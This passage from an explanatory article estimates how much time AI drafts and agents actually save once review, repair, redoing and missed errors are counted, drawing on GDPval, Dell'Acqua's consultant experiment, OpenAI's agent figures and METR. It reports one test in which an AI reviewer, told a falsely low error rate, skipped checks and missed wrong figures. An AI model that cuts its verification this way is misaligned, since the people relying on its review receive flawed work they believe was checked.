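A speed below 1 means the professional would have been faster working alone. With these review times, a model saves time only if the professional can use more than about 28% of its drafts (113.5 ÷ 404). Below that level, asking for another draft loses more time, because each one needs another review. Newer models should do better than these old ones, but even a perfect, instant model could make this process at most 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109) unless reviews also became quicker.

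The inputs are less precise than the results suggest. Experts reported their own task times, and the review time comes from graders, who had to compare several pieces of work rather than approve one for use. The published speeds can also be reproduced from the overall averages, which hide the fact that models did worse on longer tasks, the ones that take the longest to redo. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 13-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. Multiplying the average failure rate (60%) by the average task length (seven hours) gives 4.2 hours of redoing per task, but the true figure is 5.4.

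### Accept, repair or redo

GDPval's rule is stricter than most people would be in practice. It rejects any draft that isn't better than the expert's own work, and it never allows the professional to repair one. Adding a repair option changes the formula to:

*Expected time = model time + review time + (chance of repair × repair time) + (chance of redoing × time to do it yourself)*

OpenAI's data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version. In about 23% of the ratings, these experts preferred the AI's work. In about 29% they rated it bad or catastrophic, and in the remaining half or so they rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. If those proportions hold for all the rejected drafts, of every 100 GPT-5 drafts overall, 53 are at least as good as the expert's, 29 are usable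 but weaker, and 18 need redoing.

Suppose repairing a weaker draft takes a third as long as doing the work from scratch, which is roughly what METR estimated for code that passed its tests. The expected time then depends heavily on what the professional does with those 29 drafts.

| What the professional does | Expected minutes | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Redoes all 61 that lost the first comparison | 360 | 1.1× |
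| Redoes the 29 weaker drafts and the 18 bad ones | 303 | 1.3× |
| Repairs the 29 and redoes the 18 | 225 | 1.8× |
| Uses the 29 as they are and redoes the 18 | 186 | 2.2× |

Every row uses the same drafts. As with light and full post-editing, the times are comparable only if everyone aims for the same standard. Lijo makes a similar calculation without assuming a repair time. If fixing a rejected draft could take anywhere from no time to as long as redoing the task, working with GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast as working alone.

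### When a bad draft gets through

All these times assume that the reviewer catches every bad draft. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, includes the errors that pass review and return later as corrections, and it recommends that studies report this rework as well as the average task time. The addition to the formula is:

*Later cost per task = chance of accepting bad work × cost of dealing with it afterwards*

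That cost is often unknown, so Lijo suggests calculating how high it would have to be to cancel out the time saved:

*Break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task*

Only the extra errors should be counted, because people also make mistakes when they work alone. Lijo's example is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that the researchers knew GPT-4 handled badly. The consultants who worked alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and advice on using it took 26.2 minutes, but 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the break-even point is about 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. If catching and undoing one takes longer than that, the consultants would have done better without the AI.

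Rare errors can matter too. The experts in GDPval considered about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic, for example for giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. These made up nearly two in every 100 of all its drafts. If reviewers missed one such error per 100 drafts and it took about 300 hours to fix, that would cancel out the 179 minutes saved per task in the repair example.

Someone who trusts a draft too much will appear to work faster but make the final work worse. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that could check nine financial figures in each short company brief. Lijo counted each check as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours of later work. Of the 40 drafts, 30% contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer checks per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs.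 By Lijo's time estimates, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average of 135 minutes of later work. The test involved one model following time estimates written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how much people would reduce their checking.

A company would need good evidence that errors are rare before it could safely skip the review. As a rule of thumb, the number of drafts to check is about three divided by the acceptable error rate. If one bad draft in 100 is acceptable, someone should check around 300 drafts of the same kind and find no errors before the company stops checking.

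### Tasks that agents finish alone

AI companies now also report how often agents finish work without any human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers agents that do research tasks inside the company. It groups tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

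| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs models for users. OpenAI estimated these success rates, and the times are also estimates.

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but they remain well below what benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time with companies' internal figures. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks.

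An unaided success rate excludes tasks where the agent needed one sentence of advice as well as tasks where someone had to throw its work away. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. If success means the same thing in both sets of figures, the total success rate in that period was more than twice the unaided rate.

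Repair time would distinguish an attempt that needs a small correction from a wasted one. In a hypothetical example, two agents attempt tasks that would take a person three hours, and someone spends 30 minutes checking each result.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without help | 46% | 35% |
| Work needed after a failure | 180 minutes (start again) | 40 minutes (repair) |
| Calculation | 30 + (0.54 × 180) | 30 + (0.65 × 40) |
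| **Expected human time per task** | **127 minutes** | **56 minutes** |

Agent A has the higher completion rate, but Agent B takes less than half as much of its user's time. The completion rate also leaves out the 30 minutes of checking.

*Atria Dawn* (2026) reports what happened to the main AI output in 627 agent-assisted tasks. People discarded only 1.0% of the outputs and used another 3.2% just for ideas, but 56.5% needed substantial revision. The agent made 75.4% of those revisions after human feedback, and a person edited the work directly in 19.2% of cases. Participants reported that they usually helped with the most serious difficulty in each task by adding information or working out what was wrong. A person took over the work in only 0.7% of these difficulties.

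For tasks like these, the time to usable work goes mostly to checking results, diagnosing problems and writing instructions. Anyone timing the work would need to record the person's active time separately from the agent's running time.

A success rate of zero is hard to interpret when nobody can run a test on the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest evaluation, which includes more open-ended tasks than its earlier ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A design that a researcher could fix in an hour and one built on a bad idea would both count as failures. METR could distinguish them by asking its staff to estimate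 the repair time, as it did for code in 2025.
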